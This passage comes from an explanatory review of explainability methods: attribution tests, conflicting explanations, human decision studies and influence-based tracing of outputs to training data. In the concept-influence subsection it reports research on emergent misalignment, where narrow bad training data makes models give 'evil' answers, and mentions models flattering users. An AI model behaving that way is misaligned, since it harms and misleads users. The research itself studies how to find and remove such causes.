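| Integrated gradients | Signs change, but the picture stays visible | No better than random pixels |
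| Guided backpropagation | Fails on ordinary images, passes with several objects | No better than random pixels |

The plain gradient's results are compatible with each other. The gradient depends on every layer's weights, so it changes when they do. But it measures the effect of tiny changes to a pixel, which is a poor guide to how much worse a new network would perform without that pixel.

### Comparing with a planted truth

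Another approach is to create a case where the correct explanation is known. A researcher can add a small coloured square to some training images and label all of those images "dog", then check whether explanations for new images with the square highlight it. Tests against a known or annotated answer are the largest group in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, with 119 publications. However, 69 of these use human annotations, such as a box drawn around the dog. These tests measure plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches a person's idea of the evidence. If the model recognises dogs by the grass around them, a faithful explanation will score badly. A map that always highlights the centre can score well, because photographers tend to put the subject there.

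A planted feature is better evidence, provided the model uses it. Testers usually infer this from the model's accuracy, but the model may be able to get the right answer without the feature. It is safer to remove the feature and confirm that the output changes before testing any explanation.

Testers also have to choose what to compare an explanation with. Some tests of faithfulness use the process that generated the data, and others use the known weights of a simple model. In the blood pressure example, SHAP's score for age would fail a test based on the data but pass one based on the weights.

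For practical use, Dembinsky and colleagues recommend several complementary tests, with a random or naive explanation as a baseline. They note that tests involving retraining or random weights evaluate an explanation method in general. Such tests are not evidence that the particular heatmap a radiologist is looking at is faithful. A check on a single explanation has to use the existing model and input, as covering the token does.

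### Conflicting explanations

Developers often find that two methods produce different explanations of the same output. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), by Krishna and others, named this problem and reported that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had encountered it in their daily work. The methods may differ on which features are most important, how those features rank, or whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

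Two explanation methods can disagree without either being faulty. Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024), in *Why do explanations fail?*, trace such disagreement to the lack of a single definition of a good explanation. LIME and SHAP make different assumptions, so their results can be expected to differ even when both are faithful to the model. Software, settings and chance can also cause differences. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, describe a credit model for which two runs of approximate SHAP, differing only in their random seed, identify different features as important. Taking more samples would fix the disagreement between those runs, but it would not fix disagreement between LIME and SHAP that arises because they measure different things.

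*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes adding agreement between explanation methods to the model's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. This may produce models that are easier to explain, but agreement is not evidence of correctness, because methods that share an assumption will also share its errors. In the blood pressure example, SHAP and integrated gradients agreed exactly, and both credited the suppressor.

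Even a single, perfectly faithful method can give contradictory explanations if more than one model fits the data. Suppose that two laboratories measure the same substance in a patient's blood. The true value is +1 for patients with a disease and −1 for the rest, and each measurement, X₁ and X₂, adds a small independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Consider two models, A = 2X₁ − X₂ and B = 2X₂ − X₁, where a positive output predicts the disease. Each is wrong for fewer than one patient in 100,000. For a patient who measures 1 at both laboratories, both models output 1, but their SHAP values are opposite:

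| Model | Score for X₁ | Score for X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 |
| B | −1 | 2 |

In the explanation of A, the first laboratory's result is evidence for the disease, while in the explanation of B it is evidence against. Both explanations are faithful, and accuracy gives no reason to prefer either model, so this is a case of explanatory multiplicity. Training seldom produces such an extreme pair, but whenever features overlap, different random starting values can lead to models that rely on those features to different degrees. In the earlier example of a lender that retrains its model 100 times, the 70 versions that refuse the applicant may not all do so for the same reasons.

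A remedy is to explain many equally good models and report the range of scores. Here the range for each laboratory would be −1 to 2, so a researcher would know not to draw conclusions about either laboratory. The range would not help someone who wants to know how model A reached its decision, since only A's own explanation describes that.

### What attribution scores cannot reveal

Feature attribution scores have some limits however carefully they are computed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. The paper proves that if the model could be any member of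 a moderately rich class, such as neural networks, these scores can be no better than random guessing for some conclusions about how the model behaves.

A model with one feature shows how this can happen. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and 1 at an input of x = 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both. But if x rises to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 while g falls to 0.88. If x were an applicant's income, a score of 1 would not show whether earning slightly more would help or hurt.

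Running the model at 1.1 would settle the matter. More generally, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then evaluating the model repeatedly on suitable inputs, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. Their results cover questions about a model's local behaviour, its use of spurious features, and recourse.

### When an explanation carries no information

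Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of result to other types of explanation in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They argue that an explanation should narrow down what the model could be. When a lender refuses an applicant, many possible models would have given the same output. A useful explanation rules out enough of them that the applicant learns something about how the lender's model treats other inputs. If the model could be any function, most explanations of a single decision do not achieve this.

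The formal version starts with a class F of functions that the model f might belong to, given what the reader already knows. For an input x₀ and an explanation E(f, x₀), define two smaller classes:

F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)},

F_explain = {g in F_predict : E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}.

The first contains every function that fits the output, and the second contains those that also fit the explanation. To compare them, Günther and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs at random, toss a coin to give each one a label σᵢ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that matches the labels best. The complexity is the average quality of that match:

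Rₙ(G) = E[ max over g in G of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ].

(Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, since the best match may be approached but never reached.) An explanation is informative if Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict). An explanation can rule out a few functions without being informative, because those that remain may still be able to fit anything. It can also be faithful without being informative. For example, "The model refused you because its output was a refusal" is perfectly faithful but doesn't rule out any functions.

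The argument is easiest to follow for gradients. Let F contain all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1. Take the function in F_predict that best matches the random labels. Then bend it inside a tiny region around x₀ that contains none of the n inputs, so that its gradient at x₀ equals the one in the explanation. The bent function belongs to F_explain and matches the labels just as well. The two classes therefore have the same complexity, and the gradient is uninformative.

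A very small change to a function's outputs can change its gradient a lot. For example, adding 0.001 × sin(5000x) changes no output by more than 0.001, but it adds 5 to the slope at x = 0. Even a model that is a straight line apart from such ripples can have a gradient that reveals nothing about the line.

SHAP uses outputs from across the data, but its values at x₀ depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with x₀. When the features are continuous, randomly drawn inputs almost never share one. A decision tree of unlimited depth can therefore reproduce the required SHAP values and still fit any labels elsewhere, so Günther and colleagues find SHAP uninformative for such trees.

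### Assumptions that restore information

An explanation can become informative if the reader knows more about the model. For gradients, it is enough that the gradient is never very large and never changes quickly:

‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ α and ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β‖x − y‖.

The straight line given by the gradient at x₀ then predicts the output at a nearby x with an error of at most (β/2)‖x − x₀‖². With β = 2, the error is at most 0.01 for any input within a distance of 0.1. For SHAP, limiting the tree's depth restores information if n is large enough.

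A developer might also give the gradient together with a radius within which it changes only slowly, which is informative if the model's gradients are bounded. A counterfactual is informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different outcome. If the income of €50,000 in the earlier loan example came with this guarantee, the applicant would know that every smaller change would also have led to refusal. Software for finding counterfactuals usually searches locally and gives no such guarantee, so its results on rich classes are uninformative in this sense.

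Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are unsuitable for auditing, or for duties like those in the AI Act, unless the developer vouches that the model is simple or the explanation stable. The recommendation seems sound, but the theorem does not show that these explanations are useless. A non-zero gradient for group membership proves that the model's output depends on group membership at that point, which an auditor may want to know. The gradient is still uninformative by the definition above, because the functions it does not rule out can fit random labels as well as before.

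It also matters which class of functions is realistic, because networks trained on real data are not arbitrary. Günther and colleagues mention accurate image classifiers with low curvature, for which a gradient would be informative. They do not yet have a measure of how much information an explanation carries, so they cannot say how small β must be for an explanation to be useful in practice. An outside auditor would also need a way to check the developer's claim about β.

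### From a faithful explanation to a claim about the world

Suppose that a model is perfectly accurate and its explanation perfectly faithful. It is tempting to conclude that the explanation reveals how the world works. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this does not follow. They describe a chain,

f ← h* ← g*,

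in which f is the real phenomenon, h* is the model that approximates it, and g* is the explanation that approximates the model. Testing the model's reliability means comparing its outputs with what happens in the world. Testing faithfulness means comparing the explanation with the model. Neither test examines whether the model arrives at its outputs in the way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

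For example, a model that predicted storms from barometer readings could in principle be right every time, and a faithful explanation would correctly attribute its predictions entirely to the reading. Yet moving the needle by hand would not cause a storm, because both the reading and the storm depend on air pressure. Neither more accurate predictions nor a more detailed explanation, such as a complete map of the network's circuits, would reveal this.

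Oh and Jin partly accept the reply that a long record of correct predictions justifies belief in the next one, even if nobody knows how the model works. They agree that the record is enough for prediction, but they argue that claims about mechanism need evidence from outside the chain, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. Even treating an explanation as a promising hypothesis requires some outside knowledge, because the chain alone gives no way to tell a real mechanism from a quirk of the training data. They leave open how much outside evidence is enough, which is the harder problem in practice for a scientist with a promising SHAP plot.

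People outside science can make the same mistake. Martens and colleagues distinguish "why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not credit-worthy?" An attribution can help answer the first question, but a refused applicant will often read it as an answer to the second.

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Dembinsky and colleagues call evaluation with people the gold standard for finding out whether explanations help, although their review covers only automated tests. They also cite evidence that people trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. A useful experiment therefore has to compare people who see the model's output and an explanation with people who see only the output, and it should include cases where the model is wrong.

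Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal JAMA. They showed 457 US hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. A random 226 of them saw an AI model's predictions with heatmaps, and the other 231 saw the predictions alone. Everyone saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The predictions changed it by the following numbers of percentage points:

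| | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The harm from the biased predictions was much larger than the benefit from the standard ones, and the heatmaps did little to prevent it. With the biased model, the heatmaps' apparent benefit was 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be a moderate benefit or a slight harm. The heatmaps could show that the biased model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image, but clinicians still did not reliably reject its predictions.

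Studies in other fields found similar results on average. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, and whether the AI supplied an explanation made no significant difference. The average covers very different tasks and explanations, so it does not rule out benefits in particular settings.

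In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) report clear benefits in two such settings. Workers at an electronics factory inspected products for defects, and radiologists examined chest X-rays for lung lesions. Some participants saw only the AI's assessment, and others also saw a heatmap. The heatmaps improved performance by 7.7 percentage points in the factory (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 points among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3). In both tasks, the heatmap showed experts where to look, and they could then see whether there was a defect or lesion.

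This may explain much of the contrast with the JAMA study. Highlighting a lung does not show whether the patient has pneumonia or heart failure, so the clinician still has to do most of the diagnostic work. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested a related idea in five experiments with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations led participants to accept fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. Explanations helped less when checking them took about as much effort as solving the maze. Paying participants more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

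Experiments that measure only acceptance cannot show such a benefit. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour*, Hur, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 63 physicians and surgeons to decide on blood products for surgical patients before and after seeing AI advice. On average, the doctors moved 50% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's when they saw only its result, 61% with a SHAP plot, and 73% with a SHAP plot and an explanation in clinical terms. Moving towards the advice improves a decision only if the advice is better than the doctor's own judgement. With a model like the biased one in the JAMA study, a more persuasive explanation could have made the decisions worse.

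## Tracing an output back to training examples

Training data attribution scores each training example by its effect on one output. When a language model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", the scores should show which documents led it to do so. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and concepts describe a trained model, but they do not show which examples made it that way.

The direct way to measure a document's effect on an output is to remove the document, train the model again and compare the two outputs. The difference is the document's leave-one-out effect. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) studied a model trained on 365 million passages, so measuring every effect this way would take 365 million training runs. Researchers usually estimate the effects from a single trained model instead.

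### The influence function

The main tool for tracing an output back to training examples is the influence function, a method from 1970s statistics that Koh and Liang adapted to deep learning in 2017. It reduces one example's weight slightly, finds how fast the model starts to change, and extrapolates to a weight of zero. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives it as follows.

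Let L(θ, z) be the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, of a model with parameters θ on the example z. Training on n examples finds the parameters θ* with the lowest average loss. Now give z an extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = arg min over θ of (1/n) Σ L(θ, zᵢ) + ε L(θ, z).

With ε = 0 nothing changes. With ε = −1/n the extra term cancels z's share of the average, which removes z from training. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

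(1/n) Σ ∇L(θ(ε), zᵢ) + ε ∇L(θ(ε), z) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

H dθ/dε + ∇L(θ*, z) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Multiplying by the gradient of an output φ converts the change in the parameters into a change in that output, and multiplying by −1/n gives the estimate for removing z:

(φ without z) − (φ with z) ≈ (1/n) ∇φ(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z).

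Usually φ is the model's loss on a query, such as the sentence about Warsaw. A positive score then means the model would do worse on the query without z, so z supported the answer.

To test the formula, let the training data be 1, 2, 3 and 10, and let L = ½(θ − z)². The best θ is then the mean, 4. For the example 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6. The Hessian is 1, and φ is θ itself. The formula predicts that removing 10 changes the mean by ¼ × (−6) = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate is too small because the formula uses the initial rate at which the mean changes as 10 loses weight, and that rate increases as the weight falls. The error would be negligible for one example among a million.

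### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian measures how sharply the average loss curves as the parameters move. If the loss rises steeply in some direction, a single example can't move the model far that way, because doing so would raise the loss on the other examples. Suppose a model has two parameters. The first affects common words in nearly every document and has a curvature of 100, while the second affects only texts about Poland and has a curvature of 1. The query's gradient is (1, 1), document A's is (5, 0) and document B's is (0, 1). Taking the dot product of the query's gradient with each document's gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 1. Dividing each component by its curvature first gives A 0.05 and B 1, so B ranks higher.

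The Hessian of a small language model with 100 million parameters has 10¹⁶ entries, which makes it too large to invert. The derivation also assumes that training reached a true minimum, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that people rarely train neural networks for that long, and that the loss often curves downwards in some directions. The usual fix is to add a constant to the Hessian's diagonal, which changes what the formula estimates. In the example with four numbers, adding 1 would halve the estimate to −0.75.

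The common methods differ mainly in how they replace the Hessian.

| Method | What replaces the full Hessian |
|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Nothing, so the score compares the two gradients directly |
| TrackStar | Average products of gradient entries, from training examples and queries |
| K-FAC | Two small matrices for each layer |
| TRAK | The Hessian of a logistic regression that imitates the network |

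Most implementations first compress the gradients by random projection, which multiplies each one by a matrix of random numbers. This makes the gradients far shorter but keeps the products between them approximately the same. TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, stores 65,536 numbers per passage for a model with 8 billion parameters. It also scales every gradient to the same length, so that a few passages with very large gradients do not top every list. Including the queries in the averages reduces the weight of what they have in common. Otherwise the method tends to retrieve passages that merely share a template such as "is located in the following country".

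For one token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. K-FAC treats these two factors as independent, so it can store one matrix for each. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its part of the Hessian has 10¹² entries. The two smaller matrices have 2 million entries in total. EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, corrects some of the error that the independence assumption introduces.

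In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) approximated a network near its trained parameters with a logistic regression whose features are the projected gradients. This let them adapt an existing, accurate leave-one-out formula for logistic regression. To test the scores, they trained models on random subsets of the data and checked whether the sum of the scores in each subset predicted how the models' outputs would rank. On an image task and a language task, TRAK did about as well as a method that fits its scores to thousands of retrained models, and was 100 to 1,000 times faster.

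Other methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't have to assume that training reached a minimum of the loss. The simplest adds up gradient products at several saved versions of the model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing formulas of this kind assume a simple rule for updating the parameters, while almost all modern models use a different one, AdamW. They compared the estimates with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 in one setting, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 for Llama 3.2-1B at the highest learning rate they tried.

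### Changing the model, resembling the output, stating the fact

A document can be relevant to a model's answer in three ways. It influenced the answer if the model would have behaved differently without training on it. It resembles the answer if the two share words or subject matter. It supports the answer if it states the fact the answer gives. Suppose a model answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. A news report that begins "Warsaw, 3 May" may influence that answer by making the model more likely to produce the city's name, but it does not support the answer because it doesn't say that Warsaw is the capital. An encyclopedia entry that does say so supports the answer, even if it was missing from the training data and so cannot have influenced the model.

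*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) calls the study of influence contributive attribution and the search for supporting sources corroborative attribution. A reader needs a supporting source to check an answer, while a developer who wants to change the answer needs to know what influenced it. Looking for training text that resembles an output is useful mainly because it takes little compute. For example, OLMoTrace searches several trillion tokens of training text for passages that match the output of the language model OLMo 2, without using the model's gradients.

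In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) measured how often similarity and influence pick out the same documents. For each of 100 prompts, they ranked 100,000 training documents by similarity, using BM25 (a standard formula for keyword search), and by influence, using EK-FAC. With the model OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents. Unrelated rankings would share about 0.1%, so the agreement is real but limited. The overlap fell to 1% when they estimated influence from gradients without the Hessian.

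EK-FAC took about an hour on 16 GPUs for each prompt, so Anders and colleagues suggest making a shortlist by keyword search and reordering it with EK-FAC. But only 28% of EK-FAC's top 100 documents were among the top 1,000 found by BM25, a keyword search method, so a shortlist of 1,000 would leave out most of the documents with the highest influence scores.

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, are more doubtful about substituting one method for another. They compared 12 methods on seven language models and five tasks. They used one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher, a test where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods that use the same kind of information, such as gradients. For methods that use different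 kinds, it exceeded 65% only between keyword methods and embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text from a separate model. They recommend that anyone who needs a substitute that takes less computation choose one that uses the same kind of information.

Fact tracing tests whether a method can find the passages that state a fact the model is asked about. Chang and colleagues searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for evidence for 5,415 facts. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding sentences that stated the fact, but TrackStar's sentences had more effect on the model. Chang and colleagues measured this effect by giving the finished model one more training step on a retrieved sentence and recording how much more probable the right answer became. This test probably favours gradient methods such as TrackStar, because the gradient product they compute approximates the effect of one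 small training step on the answer. In larger models and models with more training, the sentences with the most influence were more likely to state the fact.

Fact-tracing scores also depend on the number of candidate sentences. A common measure is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct result. Chang and colleagues found that TRAK scored 0.401 on this measure with 300 distracting sentences per query, but 0.001 with all 19.6 million sentences as candidates.

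### Models retrained without a property

Comparing two rankings does not show which documents a model learned from. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a more direct test. They removed every sentence they could find with a chosen property from a corpus, trained one model on the full corpus and another on the remainder, and kept the test cases that only the first model got right. Presumably, the first model got those cases right because of the removed sentences, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences near the top. They used GPT-2-type models and training sets of 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

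The properties were facts and four grammatical patterns. One pattern is the use of "there" with words of quantity, where "There are few cars" is right and "There are all cars" is wrong. For each pair of right and wrong versions, Sindlinger and colleagues subtracted a training sentence's influence on the wrong version from its influence on the right one, then ranked the training sentences by the difference. This removes most of what the two versions have in common, but it requires a matching wrong answer, which nobody has in ordinary use.

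With the best method, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the "there" pattern. The figure was at most 51% for two other patterns and 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, a correct result had to name both entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. At most 35% of results were correct for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. These percentages are far above chance, since the sentences about any one fact were a tiny part of a pool of more than 5 million. K-FAC did best on grammar and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

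Of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten for facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% named only one of the two entities and 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to scaling gradients to equal length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. They also cite a study by Ruis and others of larger models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which a document supporting the fact was among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

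Not all the sentences that name only one entity are errors, because a model trained on many mentions of "Warsaw" is more likely to produce that name, whatever the question. The filter also removed sentences that named only one of the entities if that entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, so some of the "misses" were in the data whose removal changed the answer. The result shows that sentences identified as influential often do not state the fact, but not how many of them lacked influence.

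Removing the data changed surprisingly few answers. On facts with at least ten supporting sentences in Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%, and the full model could recall only 261 facts that the filtered model could not. The filtered model evidently got some facts right through sentences the filter missed or through general patterns, such as which names are common answers. The experiment used one architecture and one random seed for each setting, so the percentages could differ in larger models or a second run.

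### Invented facts and diluted evidence

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (October 2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues invented facts so that they could be certain of the source of a model's output. They added new words to the vocabulary of the language model Qwen3.5-4B and trained it on documents about them. One invented fact was that a function called f2 always returns the value v2. The documents included tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. None contained the wording of the test prompt, "The output of f2(67) is".

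TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when only one document stated each fact, but when 50 did, fewer than 10% of its top 50 results stated the relevant fact. EK-FAC's recall fell from 0.70 to 0.45. On another task, where the model learned rules for sorting objects into two queues, no gradient method scored above 0.32.

Yu and colleagues traced these failures to how the methods combine evidence from a document's tokens. Only a few tokens state the fact, and the combined scores of the others can obscure theirs. Suppose the crucial token adds 3 to a document's score and each of 150 others adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total noise then has a standard deviation of about 12, four times the signal.

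The usual training loss makes the problem worse. For a token to which the model gives probability p, this loss is −log p, and its gradient satisfies

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) × ∇(−log[p / (1 − p)]).

If the model assigns 99% probability to "v2" in a training document, the factor 1 − p reduces that token's gradient to a hundredth of the gradient on the right. As the model learns the fact better, the tokens that state it contribute less to the score. Unpredictable wording elsewhere in the document still has a large gradient. This may be one reason recall fell as more documents stated the same fact.

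The proposed fix drops the factor 1 − p, which amounts to using the loss −log[p / (1 − p)], and averages only the highest token scores in each document. In one test with gradient products, recall was 0.01 with the usual method, 0.35 with the new loss alone, 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, and 1.00 with both. Across six methods, the combination raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The six did not include the standard version of TRAK, because it does not score tokens separately.

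An accurate estimate of influence may still give low recall of the documents that state a fact. If 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, so a low leave-one-out score for each could be correct. Yu and colleagues also added distracting sentences that copied the form of the question and ended in the right value but concerned a different function, which reduced TRAK's recall to nearly zero. But training on such a sentence could have made the model more likely to answer with that value, so the benchmark may count some influential sentences as errors.

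A further experiment on ordinary facts addresses part of this doubt. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model to see how much its accuracy on those facts fell. When they removed the most documents, the new loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and the full repair increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. Choosing the top tokens made little difference here, so the change of loss is the better supported part of the repair.

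### Why keyword search sometimes wins

BM25 counts how often a query's words occur in a document and gives rare words more weight. The weight is roughly log(N/m) for a word that occurs in m of N documents. In a collection of a million documents, a name found in ten has a weight of about 11.5, and a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. A passage that states a fact nearly always contains the names in the question, so BM25 is a good way to find passages that support an answer.

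In one of the two controlled experiments, names like f2 appeared almost only in the documents about that function, so BM25 found those documents easily even though their wording differed from the question's. In the other, by Sindlinger and colleagues, BM25 reached 100% for reflexives, which depend on a handful of words such as "himself", but fell below the best influence method for facts and for two of the other patterns. The result for facts is partly due to subtracting the wrong answer's score from the right answer's. If the right answer is "Paris is in France" and the wrong one is "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel and only the country names count, so a sentence that mentions only France scores as highly as one that mentions both Paris and France.

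Shared words between an output and a training example matter less when a model learns a behaviour. In the instruction data that Schoenegger and Roth examined, repeated prompt templates often determined which documents BM25 returned. Methods using gradients and embeddings more often grouped examples by the kind of response, such as refusals, even when the subjects were unrelated. BM25 also doesn't use the model, so it would return the same documents for a model that had learned nothing from them.

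### Influence on a concept

A developer may want to know why a model flatters its users in general, and a single flattering reply is a poor query for that purpose. Its gradient also depends on the reply's topic and wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the reply with the activation of a concept. If v is a concept's direction at one layer and a(x) is the layer's activations for the input x, the score of a training example z is

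∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Researchers tested concept influence on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples were bad, ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores and trained again. Another language model then judged how "evil" the answers were. On all four datasets, selecting examples by concept influence changed the behaviour more predictably than selecting them by ordinary influence functions. In some cases, a model trained on only the 10% to 20% of examples with the highest scores behaved worse than one trained on the full mixture.

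A much faster version measures only how active the concept is in each training example, v · a(z). It processed 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence. However, it measures resemblance inside the model and does not estimate the effect of removing an example. It sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were mistakes in school mathematics, which look nothing like the "evil" replies they helped to cause.

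The version that needs less compute did well on a real dataset of conversations. Training on the whole dataset raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest also raised the instruction-following score to 67, but the "evil" score only to 0.8.

Kowal and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder to sort the training examples into groups and added up each group's influence. For a reply about violent revenge that also mentioned privacy and identity checks, ordinary influence functions favoured groups with labels such as "legal terms" and "tax relief". Concept influence favoured groups about criminality, oppression and conspiracy theories. The labels make the result easier to read, but the random baselines of Korznikov and colleagues are a reason to treat the labels with caution.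 Like TCAV, concept influence also requires the direction v to represent the intended concept.

### What the scores leave out

Most methods score a group of examples by adding up the scores of its members, which can give a badly wrong result. For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the formula estimates that removing 3 changes the mean by +0.25 and removing 10 changes it by −1.5, a total of −1.25. Removing both actually changes the mean by −2.5, from 4 to 1.5. Duplicates are a harder case. If two documents state a fact and either would be enough to teach it, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero, even though the model would not learn the fact if both were removed.

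Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson and others traced toxic output from a small language model to its training documents. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Coalson and others then suppressed clusters of high-scoring tokens during training instead of dropping whole documents, and toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. As in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, document scores had mixed a few relevant tokens with many irrelevant ones.

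A score that estimates the effect of removing a training example also does not predict the effect of repeating or rewriting it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) compares deleting, repeating and rewriting the same influential examples. It cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of such changes.

Some behaviour has no identifiable source because the model generalised from many indirectly related examples. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training corpus. The models still learned that such phrases are acceptable, apparently from related constructions. Every method in this section would still return top-ranked sentences for such a phrase, but none of those sentences would contain the construction. An investigator could easily dismiss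 the results as noise or mistake one related sentence for the source.

Variation between training runs, like that among the lender's 100 retrained models, can also be much larger than the effect of one document. Suppose that removing a document lowers the probability of an answer by 0.001, and that this probability has a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. An investigator would need about 20,000 runs with the document and 20,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. Deng and colleagues avoid most of this variation by repeating one recorded run with a single change. This shows the example's effect in that run, which may differ from its effect in other runs.

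Finally, influence methods need the training examples and the model's parameters, and developers of many leading language models publish neither. Even researchers with full access often score only a sample to save computation. Anders and colleagues, for example, ranked a sample of 100,000 documents. If the most influential document is missing, the method still returns a top ten, and researchers may not be able to tell from the scores that it is missing.

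## Finding shortcuts that a model learned from its training data

A shortcut usually comes from a pattern across many training examples, so the examples that most influenced one output may not reveal it. One of the best-known discoveries of a shortcut came from heatmaps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both recognised horses accurately.

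The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels, so the pixel scores add up to the output. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a line of text crediting the picture's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed the pattern before.

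Lapuschkin and colleagues then tested the suspicion. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Checking heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset, so they also developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts them into groups:

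1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Measure how similar each heatmap is to the others.
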